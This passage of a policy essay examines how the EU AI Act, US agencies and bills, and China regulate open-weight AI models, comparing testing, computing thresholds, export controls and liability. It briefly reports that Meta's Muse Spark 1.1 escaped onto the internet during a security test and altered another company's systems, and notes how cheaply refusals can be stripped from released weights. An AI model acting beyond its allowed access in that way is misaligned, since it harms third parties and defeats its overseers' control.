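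The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to its danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. If the computing needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for development costs, a capability that takes 3 × 10^25 operations today will take 10^25 in a year and about 3 × 10^24 in two. A model with the same dangerous capability would then no longer fall under the presumption.

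The EU can correct for this. The European Commission describes 10^25 as the initial threshold, and says the set of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and with how well society adapts. inno3's *Open Source and AI* notes that the Commission can also reverse the presumption for a particular model or extend it to others, so it can tighten or relax the rules. Better defences in society are a good reason to relax them, but doing so because newer models have overtaken an old one would repeat the weakness in DeepSeek's tiers.

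The AI Act is weaker on what happens to a model after release. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, someone who modifies a model becomes its legal provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. This exempts small businesses that customise a model from a provider's duties, but it also exempts people who remove a model's refusals, which takes very little computing. Other laws may still apply to them.

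Developers can use an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The current code dates from July 2025 and has a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Developers that don't sign must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply.

The Act also covers companies outside the EU that offer models there, including as downloads, and normally requires them to appoint a representative in the EU. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists this duty among those with an open-source exemption, which again does not cover models with systemic risk. A Chinese developer of a frontier open-weight model therefore has the same legal duties as a French one, but collecting a fine from a company with no staff or assets in Europe would be harder.

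### The United States

The US government has mostly monitored open-weight models without restricting them. In July 2024, an agency of the Commerce Department advised the government to hold off on restrictions, collect and evaluate evidence, and act if the risks grew. In January 2025, the department put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the department's reasoning that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks". In May, the department began withdrawing the rule. In July, the Trump administration promised in its AI Action Plan to encourage open models and left the decision to release them to developers.

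Waiting for evidence is risky if the evidence comes from weights that are already public. Waiting could still work if officials learn from closed models first and use the time before open models catch up to prepare. For example, because of Mythos Preview's head start, the government had more than four months to decide how to respond to an open model with similar hacking skill.

In July, however, the administration publicly complained mainly about copying. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible. According to Lawfare, the administration was also reportedly considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

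These measures would have different effects. The Entity List restricts what others may sell to a listed company but does not stop it from posting model weights. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai in January 2025 under its earlier name, Zhipu, and the company has kept publishing leading models. Liability for hosts would make the weights harder to get in the United States, though mostly for law-abiding users. Anthropic raised the same objection to a ban on business use, arguing that the people it worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American companies.

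The government's review of new models may not cover open-weight models. The Center for American Progress reports in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that officials finished a "voluntary" framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covers.

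MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says the framework apparently excludes open models, and gives an example of why that is odd. During a security test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which could then have skipped the review. The exclusion would thus exempt the riskier model, because Meta could correct or withdraw the closed model but not the open one.

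MacCarthy would test both open and closed models and ban those that fail. The usual objection, which he quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only honest users. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that US law can reach those companies. He is right about casual users, but he concedes that the law cannot easily reach offshore hosts. A group with its own hardware also needs only one copy of the weights to run the model.

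State laws already apply to some developers. The legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws call them the three strongest in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office. California's law requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the same office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares these state laws with a federal draft and finds them largely alike in requiring a report on each new frontier model before or at deployment. A developer could comply by posting the report and the weights together, which would give nobody time to object before release.

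### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have three main proposals for regulating frontier models, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The bills don't focus on open weights, so the last column of this table is inferred from their general terms.

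| Bill | Main requirement | Likely effect on open release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before deployment; models must meet federal standards | The government could stop the weights from coming out |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Publishing weights would need a licence |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations check developers; no binding federal safety standards | Mostly disclosure, with power to block in dangerous cases |

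According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let the regulator raise that threshold but not lower it. Under this definition, the regulator could not have extended the law to dangerous models that fell below the threshold as training became more efficient.

The July version also limited independent verification to companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer that gives its models away could stay below both thresholds even if its model were as capable as any other. The July version counted help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help was "not otherwise publicly available". This provision writes marginal risk into law and has the same moving baseline, because once one dangerous model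 is public, help from its successors may no longer count.

Under the same version, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's deployment for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or for a renewable 90 days after a full finding. The order would help at any time if the model were hosted, but an open-weight model would have to be suspended before its weights were published.

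The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill from July, shows this problem more clearly. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the bill would require top AI companies to build the means to shut down, throttle or suspend their powerful systems. No developer can do that to copies on other people's computers. The requirement would therefore forbid open release of any model it covers, unless it is read loosely to apply only to the developer's own servers, which would leave out the copies that are hardest to control.

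Hashim and colleagues judge the SAFE AI Act to be the strongest of the three main bills, and it is the only one with a Republican backer. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, its sponsors describe it as a floor that states can build on. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so whatever closed models could do when the bill passed would probably be available in open weights long before the testing rules began.

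Passage is also uncertain. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that this Congress does not pass will lapse in early January, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### China

The Chinese government's policy matters most for the supply of open models, since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest ones. President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, which many observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets the speech more cautiously. Xi next demanded security and controllability, and he ended by asking for better safeguards against loss of control. A Chinese regulation on generative AI similarly requires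 the state to give equal weight to development and security.

Webster thinks the Chinese government has not yet decided how to balance the risks of open models against their benefits. It can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it presumably found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Openness has also served the government well. People around the world now use Chinese models in their work, some of them may buy Chinese cloud services, and cheap open models undercut the American companies that chip controls are meant to protect.

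Webster thinks fear of political dissent probably won't change this, because people in China need to verify their identity to reach a large audience online, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to change it. Uren expects one before long, reasoning that a government so attached to control will not stay comfortable with powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

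The evidence since then is mixed. In July, Uren relayed reports that Beijing was considering export limits on new open-weight models. In the autumn, China's commerce ministry added 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list that requires registration before export, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*. It is unclear whether the list includes model weights. But Chinese companies kept publishing stronger models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A sudden Chinese restriction is possible, but a Western government would be unwise to plan on one.

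### Four instruments compared

A rule can directly prevent harm from open weights only if it takes effect before the weights are public. It must also apply to the developers who publish the most capable open models, most of whom are outside the EU and the United States. The table has separate rows for export controls on weights and on chips because the two work very differently.

| Instrument | Acts before weights are public? | Reaches foreign developers? |
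|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Yes, if a regulator can block a release | Only through market access or an agreement with their government |
| Computing thresholds | Yes, but they only decide which models other rules cover | On paper, though officials may be unable to check the figures |
| Export controls on weights | Yes, but they are useless afterwards | No, for models built abroad |
| Export controls on chips | Yes, often before training starts | Yes, but they slow harmless models too |
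| Liability for misuse | Only by deterring developers | Rarely, except through companies that host the models |

Mandatory testing is the best targeted of these rules because it can stop a dangerous model and let a harmless one through. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an early version that would require government tests for models above a computing threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. *The Open Weight Paradox* says that a power to block publication could face a constitutional challenge in the United States, since courts have treated computer code as protected speech. That argument may not fully apply to model weights, which are harder to read as expression than code that a programmer wrote.

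The bigger gap is foreign models. An American testing requirement would bind Meta but not Z.ai, and would not cover the most capable open weights. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because biological weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy suggests making safety tests a condition of access to the US market for every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give Chinese developers a reason to take part, but a weak one if they earn little from Americans who download their models for free.

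When timelines are uncertain, the main advantage of export controls is that governments can impose and lift them quickly. The June order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 covered even foreign users inside the United States, Khawam explains. But the order worked because Anthropic held the weights. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown also helped Chinese developers of open models, whose customers faced no risk of a similar shutdown.

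Controls on chips reach foreign developers. On November 19, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to use advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also covers shipments of these chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass them on. This may slow Chinese model training in general, but the rule applies whether a model helps with weapons or translates text, and it does not restrict post-training that needs little computing.

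Liability leaves the decision with developers and makes them pay for mistakes. In principle a developer would then hold back a model whose expected harm exceeded its benefits. For open weights, the incentive is much weaker than it sounds. What a developer can expect to pay is roughly

chance of harm × chance that victims can trace it to the model × the smaller of the damages and the company's assets

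Suppose a release has a 5% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, victims could trace the harm to the model one time in ten, and the company can pay at most $1 billion. Its expected payment is $5 million, while the expected harm is $500 million. Harm is hardest to trace when it comes from copies people run privately, because the developer has no logs of their use.

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would cover unintended actions that a model takes against third parties. It seems aimed at cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, and may not apply when a downloaded model does what a criminal intended. Lawmakers could also offer protection from liability as a reward. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. Safe harbours generally protect a company from some legal claims if it meets certain conditions, which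 could include passing tests before release.

### Regulating use instead of release

Eiras and colleagues would avoid most of these instruments, since they want governments to regulate harmful uses and keep developers' safety practices voluntary. One strength of this approach is that legislators don't have to predict which model will be dangerous or keep adjusting a threshold, because fraud, for example, is illegal whatever tool is used. Another is that the burden falls on the people who do harm rather than on a university that publishes a small model. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* similarly argues for dropping export controls that fail and keeping a mix of open and closed models, so that defensive tools spread widely.

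Rules on use and rules on release can partly substitute for each other, so a country that is good at catching criminals can allow more openness. In the earlier two-period example, waiting was better when the possible harm was 30 times one period's benefit. If strong enforcement deterred half of that harm, the figure would fall to 15, and releasing at once would be better.

A law on how people use a model can be enforced only after someone has misused it, and by then nobody can withdraw the weights. If the first serious attack shows that a model is too dangerous, the police may catch the attacker, but other people will still have copies. Voluntary safety practices do nothing about the unilateralist's curse, because the least careful developer can publish its weights without breaking any rule.

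Laws that punish misuse of a model deter some people more than others. They work well against a company that might misuse customer data, because it has assets and a reputation to lose and is easy to find. They work less well against a hacker in a country that won't extradite, and hardly at all against someone willing to start a pandemic. Punishment would come too late to undo harm of that kind, so a government needs some way to test a model and block its release while the developer still has the only copy.
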